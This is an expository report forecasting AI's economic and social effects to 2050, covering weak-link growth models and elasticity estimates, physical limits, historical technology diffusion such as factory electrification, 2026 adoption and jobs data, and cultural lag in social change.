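The first tenfold increase brings more than 80% of the possible gain. After that, AI's tasks are so cheap that doing more of them hardly matters. If they become completely free, *s*/*x* falls to zero and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). For other elasticities below 1, the factor is:

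[1/(1 − *s*)]<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup>

The next table shows the total increase in output and, in brackets, the extra annual growth if that increase is spread over the 24 years to 2050.

| Share of spending that becomes free | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3-fold (1.2%) | 2-fold (3%) | 8-fold (9%) |
| 90% | 2.7-fold (4%) | 10-fold (10%) | 1,000-fold (33%) |
| 99% | 7-fold (9%) | 100-fold (21%) | 1 million-fold (78%) |

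If *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1 or more, output has no upper limit, because people can always use more of the free tasks to make up for a shortage of the others. Growth forecasts can therefore range from modest to explosive depending on the value of *σ*.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They base this on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because the studies include firms that responded to prices by automating more tasks. They also point out that computers' share of US business income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern.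 But this evidence comes from an economy in which people did most of the thinking, so it may be a poor guide to one in which most tasks are free.

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, unlimited free software would raise US output by less than 1%, because software is only about 2% of the economy. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that unlimited free cognitive work, which they value at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. In a similar calculation that Jones published later, described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and replacing all of it raises GDP by only 19%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.2.

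These calculations hold the inputs to the remaining tasks fixed, but an accountant whose work AI took over could retrain as a nurse or an electrician. If people are spread evenly across all tasks, AI takes over half the tasks, and everyone moves to the other half, the remaining tasks have twice as many workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, output then rises 4-fold instead of 2-fold. If AI takes over 90% of tasks, output rises 100-fold instead of 10-fold. Switching jobs is harder than this assumes, but many workers could do it over 24 years, and young people could choose different careers from the start. The fixed-input figures are therefore probably too low for mid-century.

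### Growth paths in weak-link models

Economists call models with an elasticity below 1 "weak-link" models because the least productive tasks limit total output. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Machines eventually do almost everything, but growth stays at about 2% a year and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the tasks left to people are scarce and essential. Growth explodes only if machines take over every task. But with an elasticity of exactly 1, automating half the tasks in production and research could be enough for that.

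Jones and Tonetti fitted a weak-link model to US data and estimate that machines did 33% of business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Growth did not speed up over that period. Automation still mattered, because machines improve at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that without new automation after 1950, the US would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth since then.

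They then simulated the future, with AI automating research as well as production. In the slow simulation, automation continues much as it has since 1950. In the fast one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Jones presented updated results in a May 2026 talk, and both versions are shown here:

| Simulation | Growth per year | Income per person in 2050, compared with the old trend |
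|---|---|---|
| Slow, March 2026 | 2.2% in 2050 | 1.03 times |
| Slow, May 2026 | 2.3% in 2050 | 1.04 times |
| Fast, March 2026 | 9.6% in 2040 | 7.4 times |
| Fast, May 2026 | 13% in 2040 | 23.5 times |

The slow simulation would be hard to distinguish from 2% growth. In the fast one, the average American would be more than 40 times as rich in 2050 as in 2020, according to the May figures. That estimate more than tripled between March and May because growth is accelerating so steeply by 2050 that small changes in the inputs have large effects. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect the actual outcome to fall between them.

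Both simulations have weaknesses. The fast one starts in 2020 with growth above 4% a year, so the real economy is already well behind it. The estimates of past automation came from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over. If automation was really half as fast, the data would show only that machines improve at least 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of at least 3.6.

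The model also suggests that whether machines can eventually do every task may make little difference by 2050. Jones and Tonetti ran the slow simulation once with machines eventually doing every task and once with 3% of tasks always needing people. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years, although growth eventually explodes in the first case and falls in the second to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work.

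### Physical limits

Even if AI and robots could do every task, they would still need energy, chips, land and materials, and some experiments would still take years. Some of these limits cap how much an economy can produce, while others only delay growth.

**Energy** would mostly delay growth, because people or robots would have to build more solar farms and power lines. Sunlight itself is plentiful, reaching the Earth's surface at thousands of times the roughly 20 terawatts the world uses. At much higher levels of energy use, waste heat would limit growth. A tenfold increase would warm the planet only about a tenth as much as doubling carbon dioxide, but a 540-fold increase, which is how much output would grow in 24 years at 30% a year, would warm it about five times as much. Producing more with less energy would avoid much of this warming, as would using sunlight that would have warmed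 the ground anyway.

**Chip production** can also delay growth. The raw materials are plentiful, but factories take years to build, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, growth after AGI depends on how fast computing power expands. If chip production could grow only 20% a year, economic output could not keep growing at 30% a year for long unless the chips or the software also improved.

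**Land** is a real cap, since Conversable Economist is surely right that AI won't create more of it. How much this matters depends again on the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for explosive growth implicitly uses an elasticity of 1, which means a fixed supply of land slows growth but never stops it. If land accounted for 5% of spending and the elasticity were 0.5, making everything else free would raise output only 20-fold. However, people want land mainly for what it provides, such as food and housing, and better crops or taller buildings can provide more of these on the same area. The cap is strictest for things that are valuable because of where they are, such as a flat overlooking Central Park.

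**Materials** are finite too, but before 2050 they are more likely to cause delays than to run out. A new mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. Manufacturers can recycle metals or replace scarce ones with common ones, such as copper with aluminium in power lines, but this also takes time.

**Experiments and clinical trials** delay progress, and AI can shorten only part of the delay. Suppose a new drug needs four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials. If AI made the laboratory work instant, drugs would arrive after eight years instead of twelve, only 1.5 times as fast. AI could run many projects at once, but if each discovery had to build on the results of the previous trial, there would be time for only three rounds before 2050. Ruan reviews research on AI-assisted discovery, which finds that better predictions still have to be tested by experiment.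 AI could also help by choosing better drugs to test, so that fewer trials fail. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports that drug approval times have not yet fallen.

Physical limits are therefore a stronger argument against 30% growth lasting until 2050 than against a several-fold increase in output by then. Most of them could still delay the start of a boom by years, which matters a lot if AGI arrives in the 2040s.

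### If machines can do every task

Critics of weak-link models mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that people will remain the bottleneck. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once robots can do the remaining human tasks. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general work by around 2030 and the economy to be growing at least 30% a year by 2040, with things like energy limiting growth later. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation implies that such robots will not arrive until the 2040s or later, and the blogger thinks this difference in timing accounts for nearly all of the disagreement.

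The forecast is demanding for robots, which still struggled to fold laundry and wash dishes in May 2026, according to Shenk. But Jones and Tonetti can't show whether recent AI has changed the pace of automation, because their data end in 2023 or earlier.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that the model treats new ideas as improving every task at once, whereas companies would direct research at the bottlenecks. Because of Baumol's cost disease, if 90% of tasks become free, nearly all spending moves to the other 10%, so the reward for automating those tasks becomes enormous. Coey also suggests adding digital workers that investment can multiply, which would remove the slow growth of human labour from the model. He has not built such a model, but *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite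 bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. With AGI and enough computing power, machines do all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but labour's share of income falls towards zero.

This result assumes that machines can do all essential physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens if some of it is very hard to automate. While computing power is limited, people keep some of this work because automating it would take too much computing power. If computing power grows without limit, they keep essential work only if no amount of computing can automate it. High computing requirements therefore delay automation, but only an essential task that machines can never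 do would cap growth permanently.

### Services people want from humans

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades: comforting a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. These tasks are hard to automate for different reasons. Someone who needs a house rewired wants safe wiring and probably doesn't care who installs it, so a good enough robot would remove that bottleneck. Sports fans, however, want to watch people, just as chess fans still follow human champions even though computers have played better than any human for decades.

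Care and teaching are in between. A parent may want a human teacher but be happy for AI to plan the lessons and mark the homework. Many patients would accept a diagnosis from a machine but want a person to sit with them afterwards. Radiology shows how tasks can be split this way within one job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because they do much more than read scans.

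When customers want a human to provide a service, neither more research nor better robots would remove the bottleneck. Spending would move towards these services as other things became cheaper, and because their productivity can hardly rise, they would slow measured growth. Preferences can change, though. Most people now use lifts without an operator and book trips without a travel agent.

Suppose people in 2050 still want humans to provide services that make up 10% of today's spending, and everything else is free. With an elasticity of 0.5, output could rise at most 10-fold if these services gained no staff, or 100-fold if everyone who had lost other work moved into them. Either limit would rule out 30% annual growth lasting until 2050 but allow growth far faster than today's. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limits would be about 2.7-fold and 27-fold, and only the 2.7-fold limit would keep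 growth near its postwar peak. Output could reach the higher limits only if most workers provided services such as care, teaching or entertainment.

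## How long new technology takes to spread

In most of the models described so far, firms start using AI for a task soon after it becomes able to do it. In practice there is a diffusion gap between when AI can do a class of work and when it does much of that work. A two-year gap would hardly affect a forecast for 2050, but a thirty-year gap would push most of the effects of an AGI built in the 2030s past mid-century. People who expect a long gap usually point to the history of electricity.

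### How factories switched to electricity

Thomas Edison had a working light bulb by 1879, and power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. But in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. These figures come from the economic historian Paul David, as quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

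A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which turned long shafts. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network, owners therefore stacked several floors around the engine, and every belt ran at the same speed.

At first, many factory owners added electric motors but changed little else. In this "group drive" system, each motor turned a shaft that drove a group of machines. The gains were small because the factories kept their shafts, belts and old layout.

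The large gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, this let factories arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them, usually on a single floor. The walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, so builders could make them lighter. Engineers could also rearrange one department without shutting down the entire plant.

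Owners had good reasons to wait. Their old plants still worked, and scrapping them early rarely paid. Electricity from utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914, as large regional power stations replaced small generators inside factories. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

Total factor productivity in US manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. David and Wright attribute only part of this acceleration to electricity. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Expensive labour gave employers a reason to reorganise work, and a strong investment climate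 helped them pay for new plants.

When a similar surge from AI would begin depends on which stage of electrification AI is compared to. The productivity surge of the 1920s began nearly 40 years after the first power stations. If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 was the equivalent of those power stations, the AI surge would begin around 2060. But electric motors took only about 20 years to go from 5% of factory power to more than half. American workers already use generative AI for about 5% of their working hours, so by that comparison the surge would begin in the mid-2040s and 2050 would fall in the middle of it. The 1920s surge was modest compared with some AI forecasts. TFP in the private economy as a whole rose 22% during the decade, or about 2% a year.

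### Adoption lags across countries

Electricity spread at a fairly typical pace. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Since few countries recorded when they first used a technology, Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. Use tends to rise steeply soon after adoption and more slowly later, so growth that is still steep suggests a recent start. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) used this method to date the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They also found that the lag between invention and adoption had been shrinking for the whole two centuries. A technology invented ten years later than another took 4.3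 fewer years to reach the average country.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their estimates are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
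| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Digital technologies have spread much faster than machines that need factories, roads or power lines, which suggests that AI software will spread faster than robots. But the shortest lags are somewhat misleading. Fink and colleagues measure 4G by how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Their data also end in 2023, so a technology invented in 2009 can't show a 40-year lag, and any recent invention that is spreading slowly would be missing from the sample.

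An adoption lag ends when a country starts using a technology in earnest, which may be long before the technology has had much effect there. Even after adopting a technology, developing countries on average use it only about half as intensively as rich countries do.

### The productivity J-curve

New technology can make measured productivity fall before it rises. Suppose 100 people at a firm make 100 units a year, and the firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The redesign is an investment, but national accounts treat most spending of this kind as an ordinary cost. If all 100 people make 120 units a year once the redesign is finished, measured productivity jumps, and part of that jump is the return on the unrecorded investment.

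Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape its dip and later rise make on a chart. In their 2021 paper of that name, they estimated the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. With that investment counted, US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017.

The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because they would appear both early in a major transition and if the technology were a disappointment. Firms reorganising their work would be a better sign of a coming rise, but there isn't much of this so far. In a Gallup survey of US employees in February 2026, only about one in ten of those whose organisations had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there (TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?*).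 Most of these firms seem to be at a stage comparable to group drive in the electrification of factories.

Some technologies raise productivity growth for longer than others. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo, the generator behind factory electrification. Light bulbs raised productivity until everyone had them, and then growth returned to normal. The dynamo's effect lasted longer because people kept inventing new ways to use electric power.

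### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as major as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and spread of AI into stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into applications, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals and firms then adopt the applications, and eventually organisations, social norms and laws adapt to them. A sudden breakthrough in methods need not speed up the later stages. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one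 should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, because the thesis is about what happens after a model exists.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that are hard to notice in testing. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected sepsis that doctors had already found.

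Self-driving cars also had to learn slowly. The game-playing system AlphaZero taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game hurts nobody. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because each round of driving on real roads had to be safe enough before they could try a larger one.

New technology faces obstacles in ordinary offices too. Much of what a firm's staff know is not written down, and privacy rules or commercial secrecy can keep AI developers from seeing the material that is. Some changes also need many organisations to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are now obvious.

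Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that, with much more advanced AI, a growing share of jobs would consist of controlling it by monitoring and auditing systems and stepping in when something goes wrong. Another large part would be specifying tasks. Saying exactly what is wanted can take a lot of effort, as it does when hiring a contractor to build software. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, before which most jobs were manual labour. Many factory workers now supervise machines that do work once done by hand.

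Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will keep people in these roles, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Their example is again self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the industry, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. This reasoning works only while human supervision improves the results. They acknowledge that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. They expect few real-world tasks to be like that, but if many are, firms that keep people in charge could lose to firms that don't.

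Their thesis is less specific about 2050 than it may sound. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 and make no claim about what follows the stage they discuss. "Decades" could mean two or five, and a transition that began in 2022 and took 25 years would end before 2050. One of their supporting claims already looks weaker. In the 2025 follow-up they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up its own development considerably.

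### Could AI install itself?

Sufficiently capable AI could help a firm adopt it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. The AI could study the firm's records, write the software that connects it to the firm's other systems, move the data across and train the staff. AI that could do every cognitive job could, by definition, do the jobs of the consultants and engineers who install new technology. Firms can also take on a new accountant within weeks, without rebuilding the office. If an AI agent could join a firm in the same way, with an e-mail account and a manager, electrification would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

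Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, puts a lot of weight on AI improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the AI. But AI that installs itself would work directly on some of those obstacles. How much difference this makes depends on whether the obstacle is work that somebody has to do or permission that somebody has to give.

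In unregulated fields, the delay comes mostly from the work of putting a new technology to use. A software company can let an AI agent work on a copy of its code and undo any damage. In a European Central Bank (ECB) survey of workers in 11 euro area countries, those who used AI to write or debug code reported saving almost eight hours a week, compared with a median of three hours for all users (Cyprus Mail's *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds* (2026)). Light regulation can't be the only reason for the larger savings, because AI is also unusually good at coding and programmers can test the results automatically. Business owners would still have to trust an agent with confidential data and accept responsibility for its mistakes. But if established firms hesitated, new firms built around AI, with no old factories to write off, could undercut them.

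In regulated fields, permission matters more. AI could draft the application for a new medical device in minutes, but the regulator might still require a year of results from patients. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, few health workers used AI for diagnosis or treatment plans, though many experts had expected them to (The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*). The article suggests that health workers may not trust AI's work, or may not trust it with sensitive information. Better AI could reduce that distrust and the need for some of the testing. A capable AI reviewer might well have noticed the problem with antibiotics in Epic's tool before any hospital used it. AI could do much less to speed up changes to air traffic control, where many organisations have to agree on a new system and switch to it while planes are in the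 air.

The argument is therefore strong for software, marketing and design, and weaker for hospitals, courts and airports. It is also largely untested, because today's agents can't reliably run a long project without people checking their work. But even long delays in regulated fields don't rule out large changes by mid-century. If AI could do most medical work by 2032 and approval took ten years, hospitals would still have eight years of full use before 2050.

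### Use, output and jobs in late 2026

Judged by the number of users, generative AI is spreading fast. In August 2026, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it, and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Other surveys found somewhat higher use at work. Exame's *Pesquisa do Fed mostra que uso de IA generativa no trabalho subiu* (2026) reports 45% in May, based on St. Louis Fed data, and Gallup found 50% in February. In the euro area, the ECB's figure doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. The Harvard researchers calculate that generative AI reached about 44% of US workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. However, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer was a major purchase, while anyone can try a chatbot for free.

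The amount of use fits slow diffusion better. Workers spent only 5.3% of all US working hours using generative AI in August 2026. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow" because AI use spans many occupations and tasks but includes fewer than half of the workers in most of them. The share has grown quickly, though, from about 3% in 2024. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach about 17% by August 2030. That is below the 24% that the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected for 2030 if AI progress was rapid.

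Time savings are small but no longer negligible. The Harvard researchers estimate them at 2.1% of all US working hours, and the ECB's economists at about 3.8% in the euro area. If American workers turned all the saved time into output, TFP would rise by about 1.2%, assuming the 57% labour share Acemoglu used. That is already more than the 0.71% he predicted for a whole decade. But workers are estimating their own time savings, and they may spend some of that time on things that don't add to output.

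National statistics don't clearly show such a gain. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, finds that US productivity growth has picked up, but attributes most of this to causes that came before generative AI spread. The economist Jason Furman thinks there are signs of a gain from AI, but calls them "debatable and not large". These findings fit both slow diffusion and the early part of a J-curve that later rises steeply.

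AI's most visible effect on output so far comes from building it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the data centre boom. The extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment came from abroad. Including the stock market boom, which made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, raised the estimate to about 0.6%. Economists at Goldman Sachs concluded that AI investment made "basically zero" difference to US growth in 2025 (The Spokesman-Review, *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*). These figures are not evidence that AI is spreading quickly or slowly, because a data centre adds to demand while people build and equip it, whether or not anyone later uses it productively.

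The evidence on jobs is mixed, especially for young people. They would probably be affected first, because AI does many of the simpler tasks that firms give to beginners. In a Stanford study from August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is consistent with AI spreading quickly, at least in some occupations. Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market explains at least part of the decline there.

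The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. AI may already be replacing junior workers, with firms cutting hiring before they lay anyone off. Or employers may be hiring less because they expect AI to do the work soon, even though it has not yet taken over many tasks.

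## Social change that economic growth does not measure

Young people's jobs are among the first things researchers have studied to find AI's effects on society. A forecast for 2050 also has to cover families, schools, beliefs and governments, and these may not change at the same speed as technology or output.

### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that inventions usually change material conditions first, and that laws, customs and family life adjust later. He called the delay cultural lag. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) quotes his later, more general definition, in which a lag occurs when one of two connected parts of a culture changes earlier or more than the other, so that they fit together less well than before.

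Ogburn's most detailed example was compensation for injuries at work. When most people worked with hand tools, accidents were fairly rare, and an injured worker could sue whoever was at fault. Railways and factories made serious accidents common, but employers could avoid paying if a fellow worker had caused the accident or if the risk was a normal part of the job. Ogburn estimated that the United States needed a compensation system by 1850–1870. Most states didn't have one until about 1915, roughly half a century later.

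Germany had much the same machines and passed a compensation law in the 1880s. So industrial technology created the problem, but how long it lasted depended a lot on politics.

Lags are also hard to measure, because somebody has to decide when the old rules stopped being good enough. Ogburn chose his starting date partly by estimating that accidents killed about 3,500 male workers in 1870 and judging this too many to leave to the courts. Osborne concludes in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist* that nobody can measure or falsify the hypothesis. Briggle and Mitcham object in *Cultural Lag* to the idea that society simply has to "catch up", because people first have to decide what kind of life they want.

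Another objection is that social change often has causes other than technology and economic growth. Thornton (2001), in *The Developmental Paradigm, Reading History Sideways, and Family Change*, argues that ideas about what a modern family looks like have been a powerful cause of family change for centuries. Beliefs can also change quickly without a new invention or an economic boom. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. According to Godin, Ogburn answered the charge of technological determinism by saying that he was tracing one cause among several.

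### The United States, 1950–1975 and 2000–2025

If social change followed economic growth, American society would have changed more between 1950 and 1975, when income per head rose by about 70%, than between 2000 and 2025, when it rose by about 40%. The figures on marriage and households below come from Axios (2025), USAFacts' *How has marriage in the US changed over time?*, CensusScope's *Household and Family Structure* and two Census Bureau releases (2018 and 2025). The other figures are official US statistics.

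| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the labour force | 34% | 46% | 60% | 57% |
| Adults over 25 who finished high school | 34% | 63% | 84% | 91% |
| Adults over 25 with a degree | 6% | 14% | 26% | about 39% |
| Households with a married couple | 79% (1949) | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| Age at first marriage, average of the medians for men and women | 22 | 22 | 26 (2003) | 30 |
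| Births per woman | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Women's participation in the labour force changed far more in the earlier period. Its small fall since 2000 is mostly due to ageing, because participation among women aged 25 to 54 rose slightly, from 77% to 78%. High school completion and the number of married couples also changed more in the earlier period. But the typical age at first marriage has risen by more than three years since 2003, whereas it hardly changed between 1950 and 1975. The share of adults with a degree has also grown by more percentage points since 2000 than during the postwar boom.

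Growth explains the social changes between the two periods even less well. Productivity grew slowly for most of 1975 to 2000, yet the share of women in the labour force rose by another 14 points and the share of households with a married couple fell by another 14. Women had gained better access to contraception, higher education and the professions, partly through new laws. Some of this was a delayed effect of earlier technology, as Ogburn would have expected, but the growth rate at the time would have been a poor guide to it.

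Time use has changed in both periods. Women's housework fell from about 30 hours a week in 1965 to 24 in 1975, while men's rose from about five hours to seven. The largest recent change is in time spent at home, which for American adults was about an hour and 40 minutes more per day in 2022 than in 2003. That is a big change in daily life, but it doesn't show up in GDP as a gain or a loss.

### A generation of rapid growth in South Korea

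South Korea shows what much faster growth can do. The economist Claudia Goldin (2024), in *Babies and the Macroeconomy*, follows a typical Korean family from the late 1950s, when the parents were born, to about 2005, when their children were old enough to marry:

| | Around 1960 | 1980 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head, in constant dollars | $1,400 | $6,000 | $27,000 |
| Share of people in rural areas | 72% | 43% | about 19% |
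| Births per woman | 6 | 3 | just over 1 |

Korean income per head more than quadrupled in each generation, growing by 6 to 7% a year. Total output grew faster, by roughly 7 to 9% a year, because the population was also growing. The AI experts forecast growth of 5.3% a year with rapid AI progress. Even if that lasted 24 years, it would add up to somewhat less growth than one Korean generation had.

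Some of the largest social effects came late. Goldin argues that the parents' generation had less conflict over family roles because women did not yet have time to get more education and enter the labour market. Between 1995 and 2005, the share of Korean women aged 25 to 34 with some higher education rose from 24% to 51%. Fertility kept falling after growth had slowed and reached 0.78 births per woman in 2022, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025).

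Goldin's explanation is a modern version of cultural lag. Each person's preferred number of children depends partly on the traditions they grew up with and partly on current conditions, and men give more weight to tradition because they benefit more from it. In her model:

husband's preferred number ÷ wife's preferred number = (income now ÷ parents' income)<sup>*δ* × *w*</sup>

Here *δ* measures how strongly higher income reduces the number of children people want, and *w* is the extra weight that men give to tradition. Suppose *δ* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.4. If income rises 1.6-fold in a generation, the husband wants about 10% more children than his wife does. If it rises 4.5-fold, he wants about 35% more. Goldin assumes that the less housework and childcare men do, the closer the couple's decision is to what the wife wants.

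The evidence fits this fairly well. In Japan and Italy, which also grew rapidly after the war, women do about three hours more unpaid work a day than men, and in 2019 they had 1.36 children each in Japan and 1.27 in Italy. In Sweden and Denmark, where growth was steadier, the gap is less than an hour and women had 1.7 children each. But the countries that grew suddenly also have strong Catholic, Orthodox or East Asian family traditions. The Institute for Family Studies' *Does the Pace of Economic Growth Affect Fertility Rates* points out that these traditions could explain the difference instead. Goldin herself notes that fertility in China fell sharply long before the one-child policy, for reasons that aren't entirely clear.

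South Korea is also an imperfect guide to an AI boom. Koreans were adopting machines and ways of working that already existed elsewhere, and much of the social change came from people leaving farms for cities. Most Americans already live in cities and have few children. Still, if social effects take a generation to appear, much of the change in family life caused by a boom in the 2030s would come after 2050.

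### What will change slowly

Roughly nine in ten of the world's adults in 2050 are already alive. About half of American adults in 2050 will be 50 or older, so most of that group had finished their education before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They will still have habits, friendships and marriages formed before then. Adults can change their opinions, as polls on same-sex marriage show, but few will start their lives over.

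Even a dramatic medical advance would have little effect on the size of the population by 2050. If nobody in the United States died from 2040 onward, the population in 2050 would be only about 10% larger than it would otherwise be.

Buildings change slowly too. If American builders keep adding about 1.5 million homes a year, around four fifths of the homes in 2050 will be ones that exist today. Most cities will keep their present street plans. These forecasts are for ordinary growth, though. South Korea housed millions of new city dwellers within twenty years, and capable construction robots could presumably build faster.

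Countries typically replace their constitutions after about 19 years, although the US constitution has lasted since 1789. South Korea began its Sixth Republic within 40 years of its first. A country can also keep its constitution for 25 years and still change how people save, borrow and pay for government. Slime Mold Time Mold, one of the blogs whose predictions for 2050 the writer Erik Hoel collected, noted that the United States has had a permanent income tax only since 1913, 401(k) retirement accounts since 1978 and modern credit scores since 1989.

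### What could change quickly

**Work** gives people status and a daily routine as well as an income, and all three could change if AI took over most jobs. Retirement is a partial precedent. The share of American men over 65 in the labour force fell from 46% in 1950 to 22% in 1975. Pensions replaced much of their income, and retirement became a respectable stage of life. A 30-year-old without a job might find it harder not to feel useless, particularly if friends still had jobs. Researchers have begun to survey experts about labour-force participation, life satisfaction and relationships together.

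**Companionship** could change faster than work, because people can start using AI companions without a new factory or an employer's permission. According to the Census Bureau, 29% of American households consist of one person, up from 20% in 1975. People who live alone aren't necessarily lonely, but they have more time when they might talk to an AI.

**Education** changes slowly when measured across all adults, since most of them left school long ago, but it can change much faster for children. If AI tutors replaced most classroom teaching in 2035, school-age Americans in 2050 would have had a different kind of schooling from their parents.

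The public could lose **political power** without any change to the constitution. Governments have long needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives the public some leverage over them. If machines produced most of the output and did most of the fighting, people would still have votes but less other leverage. This isn't inevitable, since Norway has stayed democratic while earning a great deal from oil, although it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

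**Lifespan** rose by about four years in the United States between 1950 and 1975, and by only about two between 2000 and 2024. A treatment that slowed ageing could have social effects long before it changed the number of old people. A 60-year-old who expected to live to 120 might go back to university or leave an unhappy marriage, and pension funds would be in trouble immediately.

### Digital minds

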